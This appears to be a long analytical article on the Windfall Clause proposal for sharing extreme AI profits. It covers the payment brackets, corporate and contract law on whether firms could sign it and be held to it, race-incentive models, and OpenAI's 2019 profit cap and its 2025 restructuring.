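In the second example, a firm makes $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when the OECD forecasts that GWP will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, more than Americans gave to charity in 2018.

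O'Keefe and colleagues chose the $5 trillion only for illustration and noted that advanced AI might make GWP larger than the forecast. If GWP were twice as large, at $536 trillion, the $5 trillion would be just under 1% of it, and the firm would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. The smaller payment is reasonable if the extra growth has made most people richer. But if the growth has gone mainly to the owners of a few AI companies, the firm would owe less in the situation that worried the Clause's designers.

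### Why the payment never jumps

Suppose GWP were $100 trillion and the 20% rate applied to a firm's whole profit once it passed 1% of GWP, or $1 trillion. A firm that made $999 billion and paid 1% would keep $989 billion. If it made $2 billion more, it would pay 20% of everything and keep only $801 billion. It would have to make about $1.24 trillion to keep $989 billion again. Until then, it would do better to waste the extra profit, perhaps on unneeded buildings, than to report it.

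Under the actual brackets, a firm that passes the threshold by one dollar owes 20 cents more, so it always gains by earning more. But it still has a stronger reason to hide profits above the threshold, where each hidden dollar saves it 20 cents, than below it, where each saves one cent.

Rising rates also give a firm a reason to split up. One company with profits of 3% of GWP would owe 0.409% of GWP, while three companies with 1% each would together owe 0.027%, about a fifteenth as much. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want to count the profits of a parent company and all its subsidiaries together. This prevents a signatory from owing less by shifting profits to subsidiaries, but three independent competitors would still owe the lower amount. If a handful of firms earned AI's extreme profits instead of one, the public would receive far less from the same total under this schedule, even if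 the same few investors owned shares in all of them.

### Which companies would pay today

In 2018, when gross world product (GWP) was about $85.8 trillion, only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, made enough profit to owe anything under the clause. Its $111 billion profit was 0.13% of GWP. Apple came second with $59.5 billion, which O’Keefe and colleagues put at about 0.06% of GWP, though it is closer to 0.07%. They found no company in history whose profits had reached 1% of GWP.

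If world output has grown by half since then, to about $129 trillion, payments now begin at profits of $129 billion a year and the 20% rate begins at $1.29 trillion. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train and run advanced AI, earned $65.3 billion after tax in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four quarters like that would bring it $261 billion. The Clause counts profits before tax, and adding tax back at 21% would raise the total to about $331 billion. Nvidia would then owe about $2 billion if it had signed.

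This conclusion does not depend much on the estimate of GWP. With profits of $261 billion a year, Nvidia would avoid payment only if the world economy had more than tripled since 2018. But the payment would be tiny for a company that, Xinhua reports, returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in that one quarter. To reach the 20% rate, Nvidia would need about five times its current after-tax profits. Apple would have to slightly more than double its 2018 profits before it owed anything.

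OpenAI and Anthropic would also owe nothing until their annual profits exceeded $129 billion. A lab with $100 billion in sales and $110 billion in costs would owe nothing, however close it was to AGI. Reported profits depend partly on accounting rules. A lab that rents computing power deducts the whole cost that year, while one that buys chips spreads the cost over several years and may therefore report a profit sooner.

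Much of what AI labs spend on computing goes to Nvidia, their main chip supplier, either directly or through the cloud companies that buy its chips. A profit-based clause would probably apply to Nvidia before it applied to the labs most likely to build AGI. That is reasonable if the aim is to share the money AI makes, since Nvidia is making a great deal of it. But a campaign that signed up only the AI labs would miss those profits, and a lab could gain enormous influence while still losing money.

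### Other ways to measure a windfall

A schedule based on market value, the total price of a company's shares, would deal with this better, because investors may value a company at a trillion dollars years before it makes a profit. Directors can also reduce reported profits by spending more, but they have little reason to push down their own share price. For this reason O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he increasingly thought market value might be the right measure. But O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company might then owe money in a year when it had no profits to pay with.

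The company could pay in shares instead. If it had 900 shares and gave 100 new ones to a charity, the charity would receive a tenth of all future dividends. Or the company could give the charity contingent convertible bonds when it signed the clause. These are loans that turn into shares only if a specified event occurs, in this case the company earning windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped such arrangements would also help signatories raise money, because a company could sell new investors shares with a better claim to the windfall than the charity's.

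A commenter on *FHI Report*, an online summary of the proposal, doubted that this would help. The commenter, who had spent five years as an equity analyst, argued that paying in shares is much the same as paying in cash. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new shares, and one that owes shares can use cash to buy back the same number. Either way, investors lose the same part of the company's future profits.

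The commenter thought that exempting new shares from the Clause would reassure new investors but make the Clause easy to escape. If a company with 80 shares signed and then issued 10 exempt ones, the top rate would fall from 50% to 44.4%, because the Clause would cover only 80 of the 90 shares. A start-up that goes through many rounds of funding might dilute the covered shares to about 1% of the total and then buy them back. O'Keefe replied that, according to feedback since the report, the best option was probably for the company to issue very low-ranking shares and put them in a trust when it signed, while they were worth little.

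In another variant, firms that are more likely to succeed would promise less, so that the promise costs every signatory the same on average. A leader with a 10% chance of a windfall might promise $50 billion, and an outsider with a 1% chance $500 billion. Each promise would cost $5 billion on average. This seems fair to the firms, but the public would get the smallest payment from the firm most likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues also considered a cap on what each share could ever earn, similar to the limit OpenAI had put on its investors' returns in 2019, and an adjustment for the taxes a firm pays. The tax adjustment could matter a great deal in the top bracket, where a firm that gave away 50 cents of a dollar and also paid 21% tax on the whole dollar would keep only 29 cents.

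### Who would receive the money

If the $488 billion in the report's second example were shared equally among ten billion people, each would get about $49. A poor family would welcome that, but it would be of little use to an accountant in Toronto who had lost her job to AI. If the money went only to the poorest tenth, they would get about $490 each, and the accountant would get nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest considering effectiveness, accountability, legitimacy and firm buy-in when choosing between such plans.

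Effectiveness means doing as much good as possible with each dollar. Accountability means preventing the people in charge from using the money for themselves or their own country, for example by having at least two people approve each payment. Legitimacy means giving the people the fund is meant to help some say in it, perhaps by letting them elect some of its managers. Firm buy-in means making the plan attractive enough for companies to sign. One suggestion is to give them some influence over the spending, which is awkward because the Clause is partly intended to limit powerful firms' influence over how the gains from AI are used.

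The report describes three possible distributors. In the first, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts in fields such as public health and economics would choose projects with strong evidence behind them. The experts would live in different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own. Usually only state attorneys general can sue the managers of an American charity for misusing its money, so the fund could give an outside party a contractual right to sue its managers if they neglected its purpose. This plan would probably do the most good per dollar, but the most effective projects are concentrated in the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might resent getting nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest keeping those people's support by setting aside a fixed amount for every country.

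The Windfall Trust would instead make every living person an equal beneficiary. O’Keefe developed the idea with Anthony Aguirre and Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute. Because a single trust with eight billion beneficiaries would be hard to run, he suggested one for perhaps every 100,000 people, or 80,000 in all. Equal payments are easy to understand and leave little room for favouritism. But O’Keefe and colleagues cite findings by the charity evaluator GiveWell that some health programmes, including malaria prevention, do more good than giving out the same amount in cash. Individuals who each receive $49 are also unlikely to pay for things that benefit everyone, such as basic research.

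The third distributor, the AI for Good Fund, would use AI to work towards the United Nations' development goals, which include ending hunger and extreme poverty. Separate teams would take on areas such as health or infrastructure. A board of governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives would create new teams and close those that performed badly. Firms might like this plan best, because it would show the public what AI can do. It would also be the easiest for them to exploit, since a team might need AI systems that only the signatory could provide. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a firm count such help towards its payment only if the team had asked for it.

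All three plans cross borders, which was one of O'Keefe's main reasons for preferring the Clause to a higher corporate tax. If an American company made the windfall, a tax on it would mostly help Americans, while a farmer in Malawi whose country had no AI industry to tax would get very little. But a government can make people pay, and its voters can remove it if it wastes the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a well-designed global tax should replace payments under the Clause, and suggest that an independent body could decide whether a tax was good enough.

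### Sharing profits but not control

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the Clause would distribute the profits from AI but leave control of the technology in private hands. They consider the question of who should control it more complex and leave it to others. Bostrom's sketch also left this question open. Under the Clause's brackets, a company with annual profits of 20% of GWP would pay out about a third of them, keep 13% of GWP each year, and retain control of its AI.

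The Windfall Trust could in theory save its income and buy the company. The report mentions this possibility mainly because the purchase would return some money to investors. In the 2060 example, the company would cost $50 trillion at ten times its yearly profits. The Trust would need more than a hundred years of payments to afford it, even if it gave nothing away in the meantime.

O’Keefe and colleagues discuss a plan that would share control directly. A public fund would buy shares in AI companies now and give everyone dividends and votes that they could not sell. This would be very expensive, and many boards could block it with a poison pill, a takeover defence that often takes effect when one buyer holds 10% to 15% of a company. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a share structure that would make a meaningful stake impossible to buy. The Clause avoids these obstacles partly because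 O’Keefe and colleagues would make any shares paid under it nonvoting. A trust acting for all of humanity could therefore own a large part of the leading AI company without any vote on its decisions.

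## Whether firms would sign the Windfall Clause and could be held to it

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors have the right to promise away part of a company's profits, provided they sign the Clause early, even though they are supposed to run the company in its shareholders' interests. Most of their argument concerns Delaware, where more large American companies have their legal home than in any other state.

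### Why directors may sign

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges leave a decision alone if the directors had no personal stake in it, informed themselves properly and rationally believed it was good for the company. The benefit can be as vague as public goodwill. A gift to charity must also be "reasonable" in size, and judges take guidance on this from federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income.

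The only Delaware case that O'Keefe and colleagues found on the size of a gift is Sullivan v. Hammer (1990). Shareholders sued over their company's gift to a museum for the company's chief executive's art collection. One side put the gift at 7% of the company's net income, the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved a settlement that included the gift, calling it "within the range of reasonableness" without choosing between the figures. Delaware's supreme court upheld the decision.

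This is a weak precedent for the Windfall Clause. Under the illustrative brackets, a firm would pay more than 10% of its profits once they passed about 1.9% of gross world product (GWP), and more than 17% once they passed about 6.4%. A judge who looked only at the year of payment could easily find payments that large unreasonable.

O'Keefe and colleagues therefore argue that a judge should look at the clause's expected cost on the day of signing, as with stock options. In 2005, Facebook, recently valued at about $100 million, gave Mark Zuckerberg options to buy shares at 6 cents each. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 and gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for a $100 million company, but in 2005 nobody knew the shares would be worth so much.

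The comparison with stock options is good on timing but weaker on what the company gets in return. Options give an executive a reason to stay and to make the shares more valuable, while a promise to charity has to benefit the company in some other way. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that such a promise would help a firm recruit idealistic researchers and make governments less likely to seize or heavily tax it. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one, though such firms may differ in other ways. Directors need reasonable grounds for believing that the firm would benefit, but they do not have to prove it to a court.

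Shareholders would find it hard to undo the Clause once a firm had signed it. They normally have three years to challenge a decision, starting from the day the directors made it. In Kahn v. Seaboard, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986, arguing that each payment was a new wrong. The court disagreed because the payments only carried out the contract. An investor unhappy about a windfall payment in 2060 would therefore be decades too late to challenge a Clause signed in the 2020s.

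### What the promise costs

To estimate the cost at signing, O'Keefe and colleagues returned to their firm that makes $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488.12 billion. They supposed that in 2019 the firm had a 1% chance of such profits, and that it would then owe the same sum every year for ever. Because money due in the distant future is worth less today, they took off 10% for each year of waiting:

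0.01 × $488.12 billion × (0.9^41 + 0.9^42 + …) = $649 million

The usual way to apply a 10% discount rate is to divide by 1.1 for each year, because $1 invested at 10% becomes $1.10 a year later. Multiplying by 0.9 amounts to a rate of 11.1%, and over 41 years or more the difference adds up. The usual method gives

0.01 × $488.12 billion × (1/1.1^41 + 1/1.1^42 + …) = $1.08 billion

which is two-thirds more.

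Their conclusion still holds after the correction. They had compared the cost with the $414 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year (all sums are in 2010 dollars). The corrected cost, $1.08 billion, is 2.6 times Gilead's gift instead of about 1.6 times. But it covers everything the firm might ever owe. Spread over all future years, it comes to about $108 million a year, roughly a quarter of what Gilead gave in 2015.

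The estimate depends far more on how likely the windfall is and how soon it comes. If the yearly payment stays at $488.12 billion, the usual method gives these costs at signing:

| Chance of the windfall | First payment in 41 years | In 20 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.08 billion | $8 billion | $21 billion |
| 10% | $10.8 billion | $80 billion | $207 billion |
| 50% | $54 billion | $399 billion | $1,035 billion |

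A board could reasonably accept the cost in the top left corner for goodwill, but in the bottom right corner it would be giving away about $1 trillion.

### Why the likeliest winners are the least willing

A firm becomes less willing to sign as its chance of a windfall rises. O'Keefe and colleagues used this point to reassure firms that feared signing would look boastful, since a signature suggests that the directors do not expect a windfall soon. The Clause will therefore tend to attract the firms least likely to pay.

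Signing costs a firm almost nothing while a windfall looks remote. A commenter on *FHI Report*, who had consulted accountants, thought that international accounting rules would not require a firm with a 1% chance of a windfall to mention the promise in its annual report. As the firm's prospects improved, it would have to disclose the promise, and investors would see the cost just as it became large.

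By 2026, the cost was no longer a remote possibility for Nvidia. If it had signed, it would owe about $2 billion for any four quarters each as profitable as the one that ended in October 2026. Paying that sum every year forever would have a present cost of about $20 billion at a 10% discount rate.

The cost of signing is harder to estimate for a lab that has yet to make a profit, but its valuation gives some idea of what investors expect. Suppose they value it at $1 trillion. After-tax profits of $100 billion a year would justify that price at a 10% return, and the lab would owe nothing on them, because its pre-tax profits would still be just under the $129 billion or so at which payments begin. So a very high valuation doesn't prove that investors expect a windfall. But if half the price reflected hopes of profits like those in the 2060 example, about a tenth of which go to the distributor,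 signing would cost shareholders around $50 billion, and directors would need a much better reason than goodwill to agree to it.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a firm that refuses to sign may not get to keep the money anyway. If AI made a few people immensely rich while many others lost their jobs, governments might heavily tax or seize the winning firm. A partial precedent is the mining company Union Minière, which made huge profits in the Belgian Congo from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Fear of the state prompted the offer, but the company made it only after it had the money and chose the sum itself.

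### A model in which firms want to sign

Bova and colleagues offer another reason to sign, which is that the race becomes safer for everyone in it. They start from the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which firms give up safety in order to finish first and enmity, e, measures how much a firm minds a rival's success. They add a share τ of the winner's prize that goes to good causes. They also add what they call donation enmity, written here as d. If d is 0, a firm values donated money as much as money it keeps, and if d is 1, it thinks the donation is as bad as a disaster. When the winner's AI is safe, the outcomes are worth

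winner: 1 − τd

loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)

The gap between them is (1 − τ)e, so a larger pledge gives firms less reason to take risks to win. If they pledge everything, the gap disappears and every firm chooses complete safety.

Take two firms with e at 0.5 and the importance of skill, μ, at 2, which learn each other's capabilities only once the race has begun. Without a pledge, the chance of disaster is 23% and a firm can expect an outcome worth 0.58. With a full pledge, there is no disaster and each firm gets 1 − d. They therefore gain by signing if d is below 0.42. With μ still at 2, the formulas give these limits:

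| Firms | Enmity | Chance of disaster without a pledge | Highest donation enmity at which firms sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 0.93 |

Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they gain more from making it safe. Five moderately hostile firms would sign even if they liked the charity's spending somewhat less than a rival's victory.

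The result depends on a very large pledge. If the two firms in the first row pledged 10% of the prize and d were 0.4, the chance of disaster would fall only from 23% to 22%. A pledge of 50% would lower it to 15%. Under the illustrative brackets, a firm would give up about 10% of its profits if those profits reached 2% of GWP, and only 34% if they reached 20%. A Clause with a pledge small enough for firms to sign for goodwill would therefore do little for safety in this model.

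Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner pays and that the Clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed. Requiring every competitor to sign removes the fear of losing to a firm that keeps all its profits, but a single refusal would cancel the arrangement.

A firm might want to withdraw from the Clause once it knew it was ahead. Bova and colleagues argue that firms would rarely want to withdraw, but their formulas only partly support this. With d at 0.4, a full pledge gives the leader 0.6, so it would prefer no pledge whenever it would be more than 60% safe without one. For the two firms in the first row, that happens in about 72% of races. On average the pledge helps the runner-up and hurts the leader, and both firms like it beforehand because neither knows which it will be. With five completely hostile firms, the leader would want to withdraw in only about 17% of races,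 because its lead is seldom large enough to keep it safe without the pledge.

The leader might sometimes still sign a weaker pledge. If it would otherwise be 50% safe and d is 0.4, pledging 62.5% of the prize makes it completely safe and raises its outcome from 0.5 to 0.75. But a leader that is certain to be safe gains nothing from any pledge. The model therefore has the same timing problem as the cost estimate, except when the race is so close that even the leader would otherwise compromise on safety.

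### Investors who prefer firms that have not signed

A signatory would probably face competitors that had refused to sign, and investors might prefer those competitors. The critic on *FHI Report* who had worked as an equity analyst gave the example of a project that returns 20% before tax. After a corporate tax of about 25% and a donation of 50%, it returns only 5%, which is too little for a risky investment.

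That example uses the top bracket. The same project would return 11% in the 20% bracket and nearly 15% if the firm's profits were below 1% of GWP. Investors in an ordinary business would hardly notice the difference. But people who put money into an AI lab may be paying mainly for the small chance that it becomes gigantic, and the Clause reduces the profits they would earn if it did.

O'Keefe accepted that the Clause would discourage some innovation. He answered that profits on this scale would probably come with serious dangers for everyone else, and compared the Clause to a fuel tax that pays for roads and charges drivers roughly in proportion to the damage they do. The critic had a good reply to this kind of argument, which is that being very profitable is not itself a harm. A careful firm would owe as much as a reckless one with equal profits. O'Keefe agreed that a charge aimed directly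 at the dangers would be better.

### Getting the money out before it is due

A firm that owes hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to spend heavily to avoid paying. Moving profits to a subsidiary would not help if the Clause counts the whole group's profits. Paying everything out to shareholders first would usually be illegal, because a company can pay dividends only from what remains after its debts. O'Keefe and colleagues found a narrow exception in Delaware law for dividends paid out of recent profits, and they want the contract to close it.

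The firm could also sell its AI to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this gains its shareholders nothing, because the sale price counts as profit and the firm would owe a share of it under the Clause. That argument holds if the firm sells after the AI has become hugely profitable, at a price that reflects those profits, but it is much weaker for an early sale. With GWP at $129 trillion, a lab that sold its unfinished system for $1.2 trillion and had no other profits would stay below the 20% bracket and owe about $11 billion. The buyer would owe nothing, even if it then earned trillions every year.

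### What a court would order

John Bridge, then a law student, examined what would happen under English law if a firm broke the contract. In *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, he explains that a court normally awards damages, which is enough money to put the injured side where it would have been if the other had kept its word. The court can value a lost chance, but not one that is "remote speculation". A judge who thought it fanciful that a lab might soon earn more than 1% of world output could award the distributor almost nothing.

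Proving loss is a problem mainly for early breaches, such as a forbidden sale of unfinished technology. If a firm had already reported $5 trillion in profits and refused to pay, the distributor could prove its loss from the firm's accounts.

The court could instead order the firm to carry out its promise, which is the strongest remedy. English judges will not do this if the promise is a one-sided gift, if money would be adequate compensation, or if the firm would have to break a contract with an outsider who had acted honestly. If a lab sold its technology in breach of the Clause, the buyer might be such an outsider, and the sale would then protect the lab from such an order.

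Bridge concludes that a firm on the verge of a windfall will usually find it cheaper to break the contract than to honor it. If the firm owes $488 billion, has a 60% chance of losing in court and spends $1 billion on lawyers, breaking the contract costs it about $294 billion on average. This estimate leaves out damage to the firm's reputation, which might be large if it still needed customers, staff and the goodwill of governments.

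Bridge's remedies include having a panel of experts value the loss, making the distributor promise something in return, and paying in a special class of shares, which courts are more willing to order a company to hand over. Another is for both sides to declare in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, though Bridge thinks a court would probably strike this out as a penalty. The declaration would also undermine the case for signing in Delaware, where O'Keefe and colleagues defend the directors on the ground that a windfall is very unlikely. That improbability makes the promise cheap enough to sign, but can also make it hard to enforce.

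### A bigger prize for the chief executive

In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, the forum writer Larks argues that the Clause could make the race more dangerous. Larks thinks "the benefit of all humanity" is so vague that the winning firm's management would in practice choose where the money went. A chief executive who owned 10% of the company would normally have 10% of the profits to spend. If 50% of the profits went to charity, that would fall to 5%, but the chief executive might also direct the 50% given to charity. A chief executive with strong political aims could easily prefer this, and would be more afraid of a rival with opposite aims getting the same power.

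The model of Bova and colleagues assumes that donations are equally acceptable to everyone, whoever wins. That assumption would fail if each winner funded its own causes, because its rivals would value the donations much less and race harder to prevent them.

O'Keefe and colleagues would give the money to an independent distributor, but Larks answered that management would probably still have great influence over how a firm set up that distributor. The best of Larks's solutions is to name the beneficiaries in advance and make them the same for every firm, for example by giving everyone an equal amount of cash. That would remove most of the winner's discretion, though the firms would all have to agree on the recipients while they were still willing to sign.

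### A debtor stronger than the courts

A firm large enough to owe a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, or use its AI to win every case. They suggest choosing courts in stable countries, making the firm pay the distributor's legal costs, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. But if the firm refused to hand over the AI, the distributor would need a court order to get it. These measures might work against a very rich company still subject to a functioning government, but they would not work against a project that could dominate the world.

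A tax would be easier to enforce and more answerable to voters. O'Keefe nevertheless said in *FHI Report* that he was fairly confident it was better to campaign for company commitments, because they required persuading far fewer people and were easier to make permanent.

The Clause cannot legally stop a government from taxing the same profits, but O'Keefe expected it to make such taxes less likely. That would make signing more attractive to firms but could leave the public with less money. If a signatory paid 20% to a global fund and so avoided an extra tax of 40%, the world's poor might gain while the public as a whole received half as much. If governments did raise taxes, a firm could owe more than it earned, as Larks points out, because the Clause applies to profits before tax. With a 60% tax on all profits and a 50% donation in the Clause's top bracket, the firm would owe $1.10 on each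 extra dollar of profit in that bracket.

### No known signatory

No AI company is publicly known to have signed the Windfall Clause. In 2020 O'Keefe planned to discuss it with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, over the following months. Around March 2023 Larks knew of no firm that had backed a windfall commitment of any kind with a legally binding trust to receive the money. OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns was the closest a leading lab came, but OpenAI made that promise to its own nonprofit, under terms it designed itself.

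*New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* introduced a series in which Bridge planned to test the Clause in seven common-law jurisdictions, but he shelved the project in 2023 to do other research. Anyone who wanted a company to sign would still have to write the contract and find out which courts would enforce it.

### Sharing the gains without the Clause

Somebody could set up the Windfall Trust, with every living person as an equal beneficiary, before any company agreed to pay into it. This would answer Larks's objection, because the winner could not choose who benefited. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest having several such trusts in different countries, so that payments could continue through the others if a government seized one. But unlike the Clause, the Trust has no claim on anybody's profits, so it needs a company, a government or a donor to fund it.

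A public wealth fund could also share AI profits broadly, without the Clause's profit threshold. Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil money for present and future citizens, already held more than $1 trillion when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. If a fund owned 5% of an AI company, it would receive 5% of every dividend, and nobody would have to decide whether a windfall had arrived. The company would also get used to sharing its profits while they were still modest. But the fund would first need to acquire the shares. If the US government took them instead of buying them, it would probably have to pay compensation, and large stakes in several competing labs could worry competition authorities. A national fund like Norway's would also benefit only its own citizens, while the Clause is meant to benefit people worldwide.

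Founders can make their own pledges without asking their shareholders. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge, started by Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett, promise to donate more than half their wealth, but nobody can enforce the promise. The Founders Pledge is binding and commits technology entrepreneurs to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares. Like the Clause, both are voluntary commitments made early, but they do not cover other investors' profits. The founder also usually decides which causes receive the money, which is the power that Larks feared.

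Such a pledge can raise more than the Clause for a long time. If a founder owns 10% of a company and gives half of those shares to charity, the charity receives 5% of the dividends, however small the company's profits are. Under the illustrative brackets, the Clause would raise more than this only once profits passed about 1.3% of GWP, a level no company has reached. If profits reached 20% of GWP, the Clause would raise almost seven times as much as the pledge.

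## OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer known to have adopted a limit on windfall gains. In March 2019, the year before O'Keefe and colleagues published the Windfall Clause, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm whose investors could earn only a fixed multiple of their investment. Any returns above that would belong to its nonprofit. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, before it had made enough profit to test the cap.

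### How the cap worked

OpenAI wanted to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, more than it thought donors would give, so it created OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit's board controlled. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. It negotiated the cap on returns separately with each investor, and set it at 100 times the investment for the first round.

An investor who put $1 billion into that round could therefore receive up to $100 billion. If the stake earned $60 billion over its life, the investor would keep all of it. If it earned $150 billion, the nonprofit would get $50 billion, and if it earned $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $900 billion.

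A cap of 100 times the original investment is very high. An investment has to grow by 58% a year to reach it in ten years, or by nearly 17% a year to reach it in thirty. TechCrunch pointed out in 2019 that a $10 million investment would not reach the cap until it had returned $1 billion, and reported worries that OpenAI would end up much like any other AI start-up. Even if investors did very well, the nonprofit would have received little or nothing from returns above the cap.

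The nonprofit had a second source of income, a capped stake of its own that it took in 2019 in exchange for assets it gave the new company, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general. The lawyers added that OpenAI had warned investors that it might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash instead of paying them.

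### Why a cap differs from a yearly levy

The Windfall Clause applies to each year's profits separately, measured against gross world product (GWP). OpenAI's cap applied to the total an investor had received since investing, regardless of the size of the world economy.

Suppose a company pays out all its profits and its investors' caps total $1 trillion. If it makes $100 billion a year, the nonprofit gets nothing for ten years and $100 billion every year after that. The same company would never owe anything under the Windfall Clause's illustrative brackets, with GWP at $129 trillion. If it makes $2 trillion a year, the nonprofit gets $1 trillion in the first year and $2 trillion in each later year, while under the Clause it would owe about $154 billion a year.

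So the cap was far more generous to the public in the long run, provided the nonprofit spent the money well. But it took none of an investor's returns up to the limit and all of them beyond it. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a firm to always keep more when it earned more, whereas an investor who had reached the cap would have had no financial reason to care whether OpenAI earned more. That mattered less than it would in a normal company because investors did not control the board.

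### How OpenAI loosened it

In 2019 OpenAI expected to cap investors' returns at lower multiples in later rounds, as it made progress and investors took less risk. It has not published the caps it later agreed to, so outsiders cannot confirm that they fell.

The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, and notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. If the reports were right and the increases compounded, a cap of 100 times would have become 619 times after ten increases and more than 3,800 times after twenty. An investor who had put in $1 billion could then have received $3.8 trillion. An investment that grew by less than 20% a year would never have caught up with such a cap, so the nonprofit's claim to profits above the cap would have become nearly worthless except after extraordinary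 growth.

There is much better evidence that investors made their money conditional on a new structure. In the May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because the company could not offer conventional shares, and that those who did invest had required it to make changes soon. The lawyers wanted the change to look necessary, but they were also writing to a regulator who could ask to see the contracts.

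Investors in OpenAI's last two funding rounds, in 2024 and 2025, could reportedly demand their money back if OpenAI did not remove its nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* put the total at $26.6 billion, plus interest. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, reportedly approved $22.5 billion in October 2025 on condition that OpenAI completed its restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). By then OpenAI had decided to keep the nonprofit formally in control and abolish the cap, so SoftBank's approval suggests that the cap troubled investors more than the nonprofit's formal powers did.

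### Who owns OpenAI since October 2025

On 28 October 2025 the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the Foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. All shareholders own the same type of stock, with no cap on what it can earn.

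The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares at a set price. It pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, which would take growth of nearly 17% a year. The further the price rises above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI has described the extra holding only as "significant".

Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, presented the change as a way to give the nonprofit money sooner. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". He announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against risks from AI. Under the cap, the nonprofit might have had to wait decades for the excess profits.

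Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing but kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Under the final terms, only the Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N. As long as it keeps that stock, the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create other shares that vote on directors.

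In its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI also promised that the company would give the Foundation research, AI models and staff for free when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A contract gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the effective right to approve the company's safety and security decisions. Senior company staff must be available to meet with the state every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available twice a year.

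These powers are substantial on paper, but at the restructuring every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. To overrule the company, most of the Foundation's directors would have to overrule a board they served on. The states required a second director to leave the company's board within a year. Those who remain on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties from the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

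The Foundation may also give up its Class N stock. California would get 21 days' notice and could hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. The agreement gives the state no veto, so an attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court.

### Which arrangement pays the nonprofit more

Let V be the total amount that the company eventually pays its owners, and C the most that all the capped owners could receive between them. The nonprofit gets

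under the cap: V − C, or nothing if V is less than C

under the 26% stake: 0.26V

The cap pays more than the fixed share when V is above C / 0.74, or about 1.35 times C, and less when V is below that.

OpenAI has never published C. It would be $300 billion if investors had put in $3 billion with returns capped at 100 times their investment, $1 trillion if they had put in $50 billion with a cap of 20 times, and $5 trillion if they had put in $50 billion with a cap of 100 times. The table uses all three figures. It assumes that the company is worth the same under either arrangement and eventually pays out exactly that value, and it leaves out the warrant, the nonprofit's own capped stake and any new shares. The first row is roughly OpenAI's value in October 2025. The second is the value discussed in its funding talks a year later, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for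 an IPO in 2027*.

| Company value (V) | 26% stake | Cap, C = $300 billion | Cap, C = $1 trillion | Cap, C = $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $200 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $1.4 trillion | $364 billion | $1.1 trillion | $400 billion | nothing |
| $10 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $9 trillion | $5 trillion |

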